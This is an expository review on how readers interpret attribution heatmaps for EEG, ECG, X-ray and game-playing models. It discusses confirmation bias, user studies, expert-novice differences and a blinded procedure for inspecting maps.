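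Expectations have even more influence on how a reader interprets a highlight. When Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues predicted people's arousal from EEG, the maps highlighted a cluster of electrodes near the top of the head, over the sensorimotor cortex. The participants had reported their feelings by moving a thumb, so the highlight could reflect either the thumb movements or a readiness to move that accompanies arousal. A reader hoping to find a signature of arousal would prefer the readiness explanation, while a reader looking for shortcuts would prefer the thumb movements.

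The researchers lean towards the second explanation because the cluster was missing from the maps for positive and negative feelings, which people had reported with the same thumb. The comparison could have contradicted this explanation, so it counts as evidence, but it isn't conclusive because people may move their thumbs differently when reporting different things.

Expectations influence when people stop checking. Suppose a laboratory makes one heatmap for each of 100 models. Half of the maps look plausible, and a programming error affects ten maps in each half. If the researchers recheck only the implausible maps, they will correct ten faulty maps and miss the other ten, all of which match what they expected.

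Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues modelled left and right hand movements, and the maps of their most accurate models were lopsided, as one would expect for such a task. They could have stopped there, but they compared the strongest electrodes with a published map of the motor cortex and found them closer to areas linked to eye movements than to those for the hand.

### Untested claims about game-playing agents

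In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how often researchers test their readings of heatmaps before publishing them, focusing on agents that learn to play Atari video games by trial and error. They searched 90 papers and found 11 that used heatmaps as evidence, with 46 claims in total. In all 46, the researchers treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on. In 40 (87%), they also proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned. They provided further experimental evidence for only three of the 46 claims.

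One claim about Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers and shoots at enemies, was that a diver was "noticed in the saliency map but misunderstood as an enemy and being shot at". Atrey and colleagues object that no clear observation could refute this. The map highlights the diver and the game shows a shot, but the reader infers the misunderstanding. The agent might shoot at anything in front of it, or shoot constantly. A testable version of the claim would be that the agent shoots at divers as often as at enemies in the same position, and more often than at an empty sea.

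Atrey and colleagues also call such readings subjective, because the methods do not define concepts like "aiming" or give a way to measure them, so each reader decides whether a map shows aiming. In one paper, the heatmap for a racing game shifted from the other cars to a counter when the agent had almost reached its target. The paper's explanation was that the agent "celebrates in advance". Another reader could say that the cars matter less at that point because the rewards are about to stop.

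One of the three tested claims had what the others lacked, a test that could have counted against it. Heatmaps suggested that an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man had memorised positions, so researchers placed an extra pellet next to a route it had learned in training. The agent ignored the pellet and carried on as before. If it had collected the pellet, the researchers would have had to weaken or abandon their claim.

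The survey covers only 11 papers, and an untested claim is not necessarily false. Atrey and colleagues did test a few readings by changing the games, as a later section describes. They also recommend a standard form for claims that names the highlighted features, what the agent has learned from them and the resulting behaviour. In EEG, "the model attends to motor planning" doesn't follow this form. A better claim would be "C3 and C4 are highlighted because the model has learned to detect the weakening of the 8–13 Hz rhythm there, so it will lose accuracy if we filter that rhythm out."

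### What behavioural studies found

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies from 52 publications on heatmaps of images. Of the 47 studies that compared people with and without heatmaps, 55% found that heatmaps improved performance, 30% that they worsened it and 70% that they had no effect. These figures add up to more than 100% because many studies reported several results. The benefits were most consistent when people had to find out whether a model relied on something it should not use, which is encouraging for people looking for artefacts in EEG.

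Many of the biases Müller lists are forms of over-trust. People assume a model is right if its map highlights something informative, and they agree with it more often without becoming more accurate. In one study, maps made people more likely to agree with a model when it was uncertain and less likely when it was confident.

People also tend to assume that a highlighted feature matters to the model if the prediction was correct, and that it does not if the prediction was wrong. The maps of Sturm and colleagues highlighted the motor cortex on confident, correct trials and the front and back of the head on others. The same network produced all the maps, and signals from the front and back of the head may influence its correct answers too. An EEG reader with this bias could easily dismiss those signals as a distraction and conclude that the network uses only the motor cortex.

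Müller reports that an interview study by Balayn and colleagues found confirmation bias among AI experts. After finding an apparent problem in only a few examples, the experts stopped looking for other problems. Similarly, someone who sees signs of eye movements in three EEG heatmaps may conclude that the model uses them and never discover that it also relies on signals from the jaw muscles.

One experiment in the review measured what people notice. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar ones with the network's results, and half also saw LRP heatmaps of these examples. Participants named two or three features they thought the network responded to before making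 each prediction.

People with heatmaps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045). They also mentioned highlighted features more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues could not tell whether the heatmaps drew attention away from properties they rarely highlight. If so, the effect could be worse in EEG, where a map over electrodes cannot show a rhythm or the timing between two channels.

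*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment on what happens when an explanation contradicts the reader. In the experiment, 156 counsellors at a European employment service estimated whether newly unemployed people were likely to stay out of work for at least a year. All of them saw a model's risk rating, which they could overrule. At three of the six job centres, they also saw the six features that had contributed most to the rating according to SHAP. The researchers later checked who had found work.

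The counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation included a feature that conflicted with what they believed. Wan and colleagues think the conflict drew attention to that feature and away from others. So people may sometimes dwell too much on unwelcome evidence instead of ignoring it. An unexpected highlight on the forehead could likewise distract an EEG reader from the rest of the map. However, the researchers assigned whole job centres to the two groups, and there were only six centres, so local differences may have influenced the result.

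Müller's review excluded time series, and the counsellors saw a list of features. These results therefore suggest problems to watch for when reading EEG heatmaps, but they don't show how often those problems occur.

### A second explanation may not correct the first

An obvious remedy is to show people more than one explanation. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) tried this with nine people who had no training in machine learning. A model had scored an application for a higher credit card limit, and participants saw three explanations of the score. One listed how much each feature had contributed, another gave the smallest changes that would improve the score, and the third showed curves of how the score would change if a single feature changed.

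All nine participants used the shape of the curves to judge which features had mattered most to the current score, but such curves do not show this. They then saw all three explanations together, including the list that did show it. Participants often chose a favourite explanation and either ignored the others or used them to confirm it. One person had ranked the features from the curves and, when the list seemed to agree, took this as proof that the curves could be read that way. A chatbot that answered questions with further explanations did not reliably help either.

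A different version of the chatbot worked better. It first told people why the explanation they were viewing could not support their conclusion, then offered one that could. In an online study with 316 participants, this made people significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions.

The interviews were too few to show how common the problem is, but it could easily occur in EEG. A reader might take frontal highlights in an LRP map as a sign of movement planning, then make a second map with Integrated Gradients and find the same highlights. The agreement suggests that the model uses those electrodes, but it is no evidence of where the voltages came from. A note beside the map explaining this limit would probably help readers more than a third map.

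In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), many participants used an AI's explanations to strengthen their first impression of a news claim, but others examined them critically and changed their minds. Readers' confidence may not show which group they belong to. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked people to work out the goals of trained agents from different kinds of explanation. Neither their confidence nor how well they thought they had understood the explanations correlated with their accuracy.

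### Shortcuts that nobody mentioned

Many demonstrations of heatmaps start with a shortcut the researchers already know about, but in practice the dangerous shortcuts are the ones nobody suspects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) compared the two situations in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

They trained image classifiers on pictures to which they had added a shortcut for one class: a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a model had learned the shortcut, they added it to pictures from other classes. They counted the model as a shortcut model if it then chose the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

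They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge classifiers of dog breeds. A random group heard about possible shortcuts, and the rest did not. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw heatmaps made with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of a picture. Others saw TCAV scores, which measure how strongly a model responds to a concept that someone has named, or the training pictures that had influenced a prediction most. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings:

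| What people saw | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who were warned about possible shortcuts and saw TCAV scores rejected the shortcut model. Heatmaps made unwarned participants less sure of the model. They gave it a 3, whereas unwarned participants who saw only predictions gave it a 4. The warning did not change the median ratings from people who saw heatmaps, so knowing about possible shortcuts was not enough for them to recognise one.

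A map can highlight a shortcut, such as a tag, only if the picture contains it. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps of pictures without the tag gave no usable sign that a model relied on it. This matters for EEG because researchers often clean their recordings. If a model was trained on recordings that contain eye-movement signals, but the maps are made from recordings with those signals removed, the maps cannot show that the model uses them.

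The maps also produced false alarms. The researchers compared them with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for random ones. Average scores varied by task and method, from 0.47 to 0.88 for shortcut models and pictures with the tag, and from 0.41 to 0.81 for sound models, which ignored the tag. The methods did worst with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. Most EEG shortcuts are probably more like the blur than the tag, since they spread over many electrodes and time points and have no visible outline.

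*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply published the same year, argues that some explanation methods may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. It compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut. That is a fair test of whether the explanations contain information about the shortcut, but someone who has trained a single EEG model has no shortcut-free version to compare it with. Adebayo and colleagues tested only images and say it is unclear whether their results apply to time series.

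### When prior knowledge is legitimate

Readers still need what they already know to interpret a heatmap. Someone who knows nothing about the brain can see that C4 is highlighted, but the highlight is informative only to a reader who knows that the right side of the brain controls the left hand. The question is how to use such knowledge without counting it twice.

Bayes' rule shows where it belongs. Suppose a model of imagined hand movements relies either on the motor cortex or on eye movements. After a reader sees the map, the odds should be

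$$\frac{P(\text{cortex}\mid \text{map})}{P(\text{eyes}\mid \text{map})} = \frac{P(\text{cortex})}{P(\text{eyes})} \times \frac{P(\text{map}\mid \text{cortex})}{P(\text{map}\mid \text{eyes})}$$

The first factor on the right is what the reader believed beforehand. The second is how much better the map fits one explanation than the other. Take a reader who starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the cortex, and three possible maps with invented probabilities:

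| Highlighted area | Probability if the model uses the cortex | Probability if it uses the eyes | Odds for the cortex afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 and C4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 24 to 1 |
| Both temples | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2 to 3 |
| The whole front half of the head | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4 to 1 |

After seeing the last map, the reader may still favor the motor cortex explanation, because they had good reasons to before they looked. But they can't cite the map as evidence for it, since the map fits both explanations equally well. It is confirmation bias if they then decide that a broad frontal highlight is just what they would expect from motor planning and raise the first probability from 0.3 to 0.6. They have then counted their belief twice, once as the starting odds and once as a reason to find the map convincing.

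Readers can legitimately use prior knowledge if they can say, before seeing the map, which results would count for and against each explanation. The heartbeat task of Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues met this condition. The condition is much harder to meet when any of several areas of the head would have seemed reasonable once the reader had seen the map.

Knowledge can also guide the choice of maps. To confirm that a model relies on a visible shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues advise mapping inputs that contain the shortcut, for the class that the shortcut predicts. An EEG researcher who suspects eye movements should therefore pick trials with large glances to the left and map the score for "left". This choice is selective, but it makes the unwelcome explanation easier to detect. Because the maps can give false alarms, a highlight near the eyes on these trials is still only a reason to test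 further.

Researchers can also test whether a reader has learned anything from the maps beyond what they already knew. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 242 people studied heatmaps of a biased classifier of wolves and huskies, then predicted its answers on new pictures without heatmaps. The researchers made sure the classifier was wrong on half of the pictures, so anyone who simply recognised the animals would have predicted its answers correctly only half the time. The same test would work for EEG, with readers studying the maps and then predicting the model's answers on new recordings, half of which the model gets wrong.

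## How experts and non-experts differ

An EEG specialist and a machine-learning engineer look for different problems in the same heatmap. Suppose the map for a drowsiness detector is strongest at T7 and T8, just above the ears. The specialist knows that a chewing muscle lies under those electrodes and asks whether the drivers were clenching their jaws. The engineer asks which attribution method produced the map. If it was Grad-CAM, a blank area at the back of the head could still contain evidence against drowsiness.

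An engineer's expertise in AI helps mainly with inferring from a heatmap what the model relies on, while a specialist's expertise in the data helps mainly with judging how that relates to the world. Studies that divide readers into experts and non-experts usually consider only one of these kinds of expertise.

There is little evidence on how expertise in the data or in AI affects the way people read heatmaps. Müller's review covers 68 user studies, none of which used time series. One examined expertise in the data and two examined expertise in AI. The closest studies used handwritten numerals, X-rays, ECGs or, in one case, EEG but without non-experts. None compares experts and non-experts on EEG heatmaps, so any claim about how the two groups read them is inferred from other material.

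### Judging a model on unfamiliar data

In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) had the same people judge a model on familiar and unfamiliar data. The 96 participants were native English speakers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland. The model recognised handwritten numerals, either those used in English or those of Kannada, a language of southern India.

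Participants first saw a standard version of each numeral with its label. They then judged 42 of the model's answers, 18 of which were wrong. The explanation for each answer was three similar pictures from the training data that had influenced it.

| | Familiar numerals | Unfamiliar numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that people recognised as correct | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Errors that people recognised as errors | 77% | 43% |
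| Helpfulness of explanations for correct answers (1 to 5) | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of explanations for errors (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |

People missed most of the errors on the unfamiliar numerals, yet they rated the explanations of those errors as fairly helpful. They spent about 15 seconds on each error in both sets, so they don't seem to have noticed that they needed more time. Their trust in the system did not differ significantly between the sets.

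Ford and Keane think people unfamiliar with Kannada lacked a sense of how much each numeral can vary. Someone who grew up with the numeral 2 knows it can have a loop at the bottom and still be a 2. Someone new to Kannada can compare a handwritten numeral with the standard version but can't tell whether a difference matters, so a wrong answer looks like an unusual example of the right one. A newcomer to EEG has the same difficulty with a highlight slightly behind C3, which could reflect normal variation between people's heads or be a sign that the model uses something else.

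These explanations were similar examples, not heatmaps. An example shows what the model treats as the same numeral, whereas a heatmap shows only where the relevant parts are, so there is little reason to expect novices to do better with heatmaps. But everyone saw explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether they helped or harmed. It also did not include people who read Kannada. The researchers matched the two sets for visual similarity, but some Kannada numerals may be hard to tell apart even for people who use them every day.

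Expertise can also be very specific. Ford and Keane describe a study by Searston and Tangen in which fingerprint experts were faster and more accurate than novices at finding matches and outliers among fingerprints, but no better with upside-down faces. Attribution maps may likewise be unfamiliar to someone who has read EEG recordings for 20 years. Knowing what a seizure looks like in the voltages doesn't tell them what a network's attributions look like when it has found one.

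### When experts cannot do the task themselves

Many EEG models do things that specialists cannot do by eye, such as distinguishing an imagined movement of the left hand from one of the right. Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, studied a similar situation with ECGs. Their network predicted people's sex from ten-second recordings with 74% accuracy, which physicians cannot do by reading an ECG, even though they can name every part of a heartbeat.

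Two physicians separately reviewed Grad-CAM maps overlaid with the ECG, without knowing the patients' sex. They had experience in general practice, internal medicine, diabetes and endocrinology, but not cardiology. For closer review, the researchers chose the maps of the 15 normal ECGs about which the network was most certain. Neither physician could find an ECG feature that consistently matched the highlights, and both trusted the network less afterwards.

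They had expected a repeating pattern. Every heartbeat produces a sharp spike in the ECG, called the QRS complex, and physicians usually interpret these complexes one at a time. If the spike's shape differs between men and women, the difference should appear in every beat, and a network that uses it should react to the same part of each spike. The expectation was reasonable because Grad-CAM had highlighted the downslope of the spike's main peak in an earlier study of sex prediction.

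There are several possible reasons why the pattern was missing:

- **The map was too coarse.** The network's last convolutional layer had only five units, so the researchers took the maps from the layer before it. These maps may still have blurred neighbouring beats together.
- **The network used something other than the shape of each beat.** It could have relied on the time between beats, for example. A faithful map would then have no reason to mark the same part of every spike.
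- **The network reacted to noise.** The physicians suspected this because some of the recordings, which date from 1989 to 1996, were of poor quality.

The physicians could only compare the maps with what they expected, so we can't tell from their judgement whether the maps were misleading (the first explanation) or the expectation was wrong (the second). Storås and colleagues mostly blame the explanation method. They argue that the data must be good enough because other networks have predicted sex from the same recordings with more than 84% accuracy. This counts against noise in the data but leaves the second explanation open.

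Nothing stood out in 93.3% of the maps for women, which were almost entirely dark blue, compared with 60% of the maps for men. The physicians suggested that the network had learned what is typical of men and classified a recording as female whenever that was missing. Someone who knows Grad-CAM would think of another possible explanation, which medical knowledge alone would not suggest. The network's output was a single probability, near 0 for one sex and near 1 for the other, and Grad-CAM discards evidence against the class it explains. If all the maps were computed for the same sex, those for recordings classified as the other sex would look blank whatever the network had learned.

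### Radiographers and X-ray heatmaps

The experts in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024) could do the task themselves. Twelve British radiographers with postgraduate training in diagnosis looked at X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders. They marked anything abnormal, then saw a Grad-CAM map and finally the network's classification, "pathology" or "no pathology".

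The researchers collected 144 judgements of heatmaps for images in which a radiographer had found an abnormality. The heatmap matched all the areas the radiographer had marked in 22.2% of cases, some of them in 31.9% and none in 45.8%. Yet the network's diagnosis agreed with the radiographers' most common diagnosis on 26 of 30 examinations, so it often reached the same diagnosis as they did with a heatmap that didn't match the areas they had marked.

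Radiographers' trust in the AI correlated more strongly with their agreement with its maps (rank correlation 0.58) than with their agreement with its diagnoses (0.37). Losing trust over an implausible map makes sense if the network reached the right diagnosis by using something irrelevant in the picture, but less sense if the map is merely too coarse to show the fracture the network found.

The radiographers also disagreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58 and 0.41 for the two sets of examinations that only some of them saw, and 0.23 for the set that all 12 saw. If two experts mark different places on an X-ray, a heatmap with a single small highlight can't match both, so some of the disagreement with the heatmaps may reflect disagreement among the radiographers. The study also used their majority opinion as the correct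 diagnosis, so it can't show how often they were wrong.

### Students and qualified radiographers

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, compared two levels of expertise directly. They showed X-rays to 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Participants gave a diagnosis before any AI feedback, after seeing a heatmap and after seeing the AI's verdict with its percentage confidence. The AI was a poor one, right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, which made it possible to see what happened when it was wrong. The table shows the average accuracy in percent:

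| | No AI feedback | After the heatmap | After the AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3 | 40.8 | 57.3 |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0 | 53.3 | 49.4 |
| Qualified, AI right | 50.5 | 52.6 | 65.2 |
| Qualified, AI wrong | 68.6 | 65.5 | 64.3 |

Students said they had changed their minds after 23.5% of the heatmaps and qualified radiographers after 14.3%, a significant difference. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from start to finish by 9.6 percentage points among students and 4.3 among qualified radiographers.

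The students lost accuracy after seeing the heatmap even when the AI was right. Their largest drop was on examinations with a real abnormality, from 63.3% to 50.7%. Some students may have noticed a fracture but given up the correct finding when the map highlighted another area. The qualified radiographers' accuracy fell less on these examinations, from 68.4% to 64.5%, and rose to 84.8% once they saw the AI's verdict.

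The qualified group was more accurate throughout, but not significantly so. Each person saw only three examinations, often on a phone. Nobody answered the same questions repeatedly without AI feedback, so some of the changes may have come from looking again. The result still fits what we would expect, because a confusing highlight gives people a reason to doubt themselves, and those who cannot yet judge the X-ray independently have little basis for rejecting it.

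AI advice can help less experienced people. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a study in which advice significantly improved the performance of physicians who were not radiologists (p = 0.042), but not that of radiologists. Non-experts have more to gain or lose from advice, depending on its quality. But this result doesn't establish that the two groups differed, because similar improvements can be significant in one group and narrowly miss significance in the other. Researchers have to compare the two improvements directly to show a difference.

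### Experience and the style of a map

Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence-based XAI*, studied whether experienced doctors need different heatmaps. They asked eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists to look for fractures in 18 X-rays of vertebrae. Half of the Grad-CAM maps came from the network's last convolutional layer and highlighted broad areas. The other half came from the layer before it and were more detailed.

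Doctors with more than five years of experience were 6.9 percentage points more accurate with the detailed maps, compared with only 1.3 points for less experienced doctors. In one example, a rare type of fracture, the detailed map highlighted a small kink at the front of the vertebra, while the broad map mainly highlighted a part at the back that this type of fracture does not affect. Experience may matter because a doctor has to know what the kink means to benefit from the more precise map.

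The study also compared two colour schemes. One was the usual gradient from blue to red. The other used red if the AI had found a fracture and blue if it had not, with stronger colours for more important areas. Less experienced doctors did 9.7 points better with the usual scheme. Experienced doctors did 4.1 points better with it, but this difference was not significant.

Both results are weaker than they look. Doctors with the usual colours read the AI's verdict as text, while the others had to infer it from the colour, so the text may have made the difference. The statistical method also enlarged the small samples by duplicating answers, which can make chance differences look reliable. The overall advantage of the detailed maps, 4.1 points, lies outside its own 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 5.9 points, which suggests a problem with the analysis. All the doctors saw maps, so the study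 can't show whether a map was better than none.

If the first result holds, it would not carry over easily to EEG. The surgeons could use the extra detail because the highlight fell on a named feature with a known relation to fractures. An EEG specialist who sees a precise highlight at CP3 between 400 and 450 milliseconds often has nothing comparable to recognise, so more detail may only give them more to interpret.

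### What expertise in AI adds

People who build models know how much a map can depend on the baseline, the method and the training run. They should therefore be better than physicians or neuroscientists at rejecting faulty maps, but hardly anyone has tested this.

The two studies in Müller's review gave mixed results. In one, by Balayn and colleagues, people had to find faults in a model under realistic conditions, and AI experts relied on heatmaps more than less experienced people did. This does not mean the experts read the heatmaps better, and they tended to stop looking too soon. In the other study, by Nguyen and colleagues, people classified images, such as photographs of birds. Knowing how a network works helps little with that task, and AI experts gained no more from heatmaps than laypeople did.

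People with different roles may find the same heatmaps useful. *Towards the Use of Saliency Maps for Explaining Low-Quality Electrocardiograms* (Lucic, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with nine people at a Brazilian telemedicine company about a model that flags unreadable ECGs. Two were executives, three were developers and four were technicians who perform examinations. All nine found the heatmaps useful, and almost all thought heatmaps were the best kind of explanation for technicians.

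This study shows only what people prefer, because nobody in it had to interpret a map and find out whether they were right. The model missed 58% of the unreadable ECGs in a realistic mix of recordings, and no heatmap of a flagged ECG would reveal those misses. Unlike most EEG researchers, the technicians can check their interpretation of a map within minutes and learn from it. If the map highlights one part of the ECG, they can reattach the electrode, record again while the patient is still there and see whether the problem has gone.

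### Clinicians who used an explained EEG model

*Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test with clinicians of an EEG model with explanations. The study focuses on critically ill patients, whose EEG often shows patterns that are hard to classify as seizures or something less urgent. The model, ProtoPMed-EEG, was trained on 50,697 EEG samples and shows clinicians which sections of a recording matter for its answer.

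According to the trade magazine Lab Manager, eight medical professionals with relevant experience sorted 100 samples into six categories, once with the model's help and once without. With the model, their accuracy rose from 47% to 71%. According to 2 Minute Medicine, which summarises medical research, the researchers randomly split the participants into two groups, which used the model at different stages two weeks apart. Every clinician did better with the model, and they agreed with one another more.

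This is good evidence that the system helped these clinicians, but not that its explanations did, because the clinicians received the model's answers and explanations together. The answers alone might have helped just as much. Lab Manager also reports that the clinicians did better than people using a similar "black box" model. But the experiment compared only help from ProtoPMed-EEG with no help, so the black-box users were not a randomly assigned control group and may have differed in other ways. A direct test would need a third condition in which the same clinicians see the same answers without explanations.

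All eight participants had relevant experience, though Barnett told Lab Manager that even people without much training in EEG could make "a much more educated decision" with the system. That may be true, but the result on Kannada numerals is a reason for caution with inexperienced users, since people can find an explanation helpful and still miss the error.

Agreement may have risen because the model helped clinicians see what is really there, or because they all followed the same advice. Accuracy rose as well, so at least some of the agreement was on correct answers. When several people read a heatmap for a research paper, usually nobody knows the right answer, so agreement alone cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

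### How far EEG experts agree

If EEG experts always agreed about recordings, their opinion would be a good standard for judging what a heatmap highlights. Researchers often measure their agreement with kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the readers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two experts each find seizures in 20 of 100 recordings and give the same answer on 80. By chance, they would agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. They agree on only ten of the 20 recordings that each marked as seizures. The 80% agreement is misleadingly high because most recordings are easy to dismiss.

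Agreement may also depend on what is in the recording. *Pitfalls in EEG Analysis in Patients With Nonconvulsive Status Epilepticus*, a study of prolonged seizures without convulsions, uses kappa to measure how reliable EEG readings are and tests whether reliability depends on features such as the length, shape and starting point of the seizure activity, and on the patient's age and medical history. A single kappa for "EEG experts" can therefore be misleading, because a group may agree about clear cases but disagree about those where a second opinion is wanted.

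Experts can also agree and be wrong. *Rewiring the brain*, a review of AI in epilepsy treatment, describes a test that compared a model called SCORE-AI with the consensus of three human experts. The experts had a sensitivity of 93.3%, so they missed few of the abnormal recordings. But their specificity was 73.3%, so they wrongly reported an abnormality in more than a quarter of the normal recordings. The model had a lower sensitivity, 86.7%, but a higher specificity, 90%.

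The word "expert" also covers a wide range of training. According to *On-demand EEG education through competition*, general neurologists without advanced training in EEG or epilepsy read a large portion of the EEGs in the United States. They sometimes mistake harmless waves for epileptiform discharges (brief abnormal waves associated with epilepsy), which may lead to a wrong diagnosis.

In the same study, 2,270 people judged possible discharges in a smartphone app that immediately told them whether they were right. Most became significantly more accurate. People can evidently learn to recognise patterns in EEG, but these learners had feedback, which readers of heatmaps almost never get. A researcher may publish ten readings of EEG heatmaps without ever finding out which were correct. They will probably become faster and more confident, but there is no reason to assume they become more accurate.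 Practising on models with a known shortcut would provide some of the missing feedback.

### Too few explanations, or a favourite one

Novices often accept the wrong reading because they don't know the alternatives. Someone who has learned only that electrodes C3 and C4 sit over the motor cortex will see a highlight there as proof that a model uses motor activity. If the highlight is at the temples, they may conclude that motor activity reaches further than they thought. Showing them more maps will not help, because they won't think of eye movements if they don't know that eyes produce voltages.

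In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025), a junior doctor described how an ECG machine reported a serious type of heart attack. The doctor couldn't see any sign of it and was "terrified". A consultant in the same study said doctors learn early to ignore such automated readings. The junior doctor had heard the same advice in medical school but still found it hard to dismiss the machine's reading.

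Experts know the alternative explanations, but they may favor one too strongly. A strong expectation can be reasonable. If an expert starts with odds of 19 to 1 for the motor cortex over eye movements, the earlier example's map, which highlights both temples, lowers them only to about 3 to 1. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would lower the odds to about 1 to 2, and the expert should then favor eye movements.

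Experts can explain away evidence from a heatmap because they know dozens of studies and can probably find one that connects almost any electrode with almost any task. They can interpret a highlight at the temples as movement planning and one at the back of the head as visual imagery. A novice could not invent these explanations, and people are less likely to question them when they come from someone with a reputation in the field.

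Some indirect evidence suggests that experts use explanations this way. Ford and Keane cite a study by Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf in which explanations increased trust among experts but not among non-experts, perhaps because the experts filled the gaps with their own knowledge. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, people who found heatmaps useful said, among other things, that the maps helped confirm medical suspicions. Six participants gave the maps low ratings, and their concerns included cognitive bias.

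Experts also rarely change their minds. The 12 reporting radiographers in the 2024 study said they would do so in only two of 216 responses. This stubbornness is useful when the model is poor, and it may be why the qualified radiographers in the later study lost less accuracy than the students when the AI was wrong. But it would also lead an expert to dismiss an unexpected shortcut revealed by a faithful map, even though the shortcut is the most important thing the map shows.

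The novice's problem is easier to solve. A list of the muscle, eye and heart signals that can reach each electrode would supply many of the alternative explanations that novices lack. Ford and Keane describe an experiment by Dikmen and Burns that supports this approach. People without investment expertise worked with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Those who were also told why each factor mattered made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the assistant's advice, and trusted the assistant less.

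A list won't help experts who already know everything on it. They need to commit to a reading before they know which answer would suit them, for example by reading maps without knowing the task. Having an EEG specialist and an engineer write down their readings separately before discussing them also helps. Two EEG specialists from the same laboratory are a weaker check, since they may agree only because they expect the same thing.

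## Reading maps without knowing the answer

A reader who doesn't know which answer would suit the laboratory cannot lean towards it. An inspection built on this idea has five steps:

1. Write down the claim, the rival explanations and what would count against each.
2. Fix the attribution method, the display and the sample of maps.
3. Ask someone who won't read the maps to remove the labels, the model's name and its accuracy.
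4. Have several people read the maps separately.
5. Reveal the answers, and only then discuss them.

Researchers have tried parts of this with heatmaps. In the study by Storås and colleagues, for example, the physicians who reviewed ECG maps did not know the patients' sex. The lineup, which hides a real map among maps that cannot contain the claimed pattern, comes from statistics. The evidence for it comes mostly from scatterplots, box plots and similar charts, so it is unclear how well it works on EEG heatmaps.

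### Writing the claim down

If a laboratory claims that its drowsiness detector "responds to the sleepy brain", almost any heatmap would fit the claim. Atrey and colleagues recommend a standard form that is harder to satisfy, in which the claim names the highlighted concept, the learned representation and the resulting behaviour. Their example is Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The popular claim that an agent "has learned to aim at tunnels" becomes the claim that the bricks are highlighted, that the agent has learned to recognise a half-finished tunnel, and that it moves the paddle so that the ball flies there.

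The rival explanations should go into the same form. For the drowsiness detector, a plan could look like this:

| Highlighted | What the model has learned | Resulting behaviour | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1, O2 and their neighbours | The alpha rhythm at the back of the head | It answers "drowsy" more often when 8–13 Hz activity there grows | The strongest highlights lie elsewhere |
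| T7 and T8 | Tension in the jaw muscles | It answers "drowsy" more often when fast activity there fades | T7 and T8 are no stronger than the average electrode |
| Fp1 and Fp2 | Blinks | Its answers change when someone removes the blinks | Fp1 and Fp2 stay blank on recordings full of blinks |

A model can use all three signals at once, so the plan also has to define "strongest". One possible rule requires at least three of the five strongest electrodes to lie in a named region at the back of the head. If that region contains 10 of 64 electrodes, a random ranking would meet the rule about 2.4% of the time. If the laboratory instead looks at the map first and then picks whichever of six such regions fits, the chance of a match rises to about 14%. Both figures are too low for real EEG because neighbouring electrodes tend to have similar attributions, but the sixfold difference comes entirely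 from choosing the region after seeing the map.

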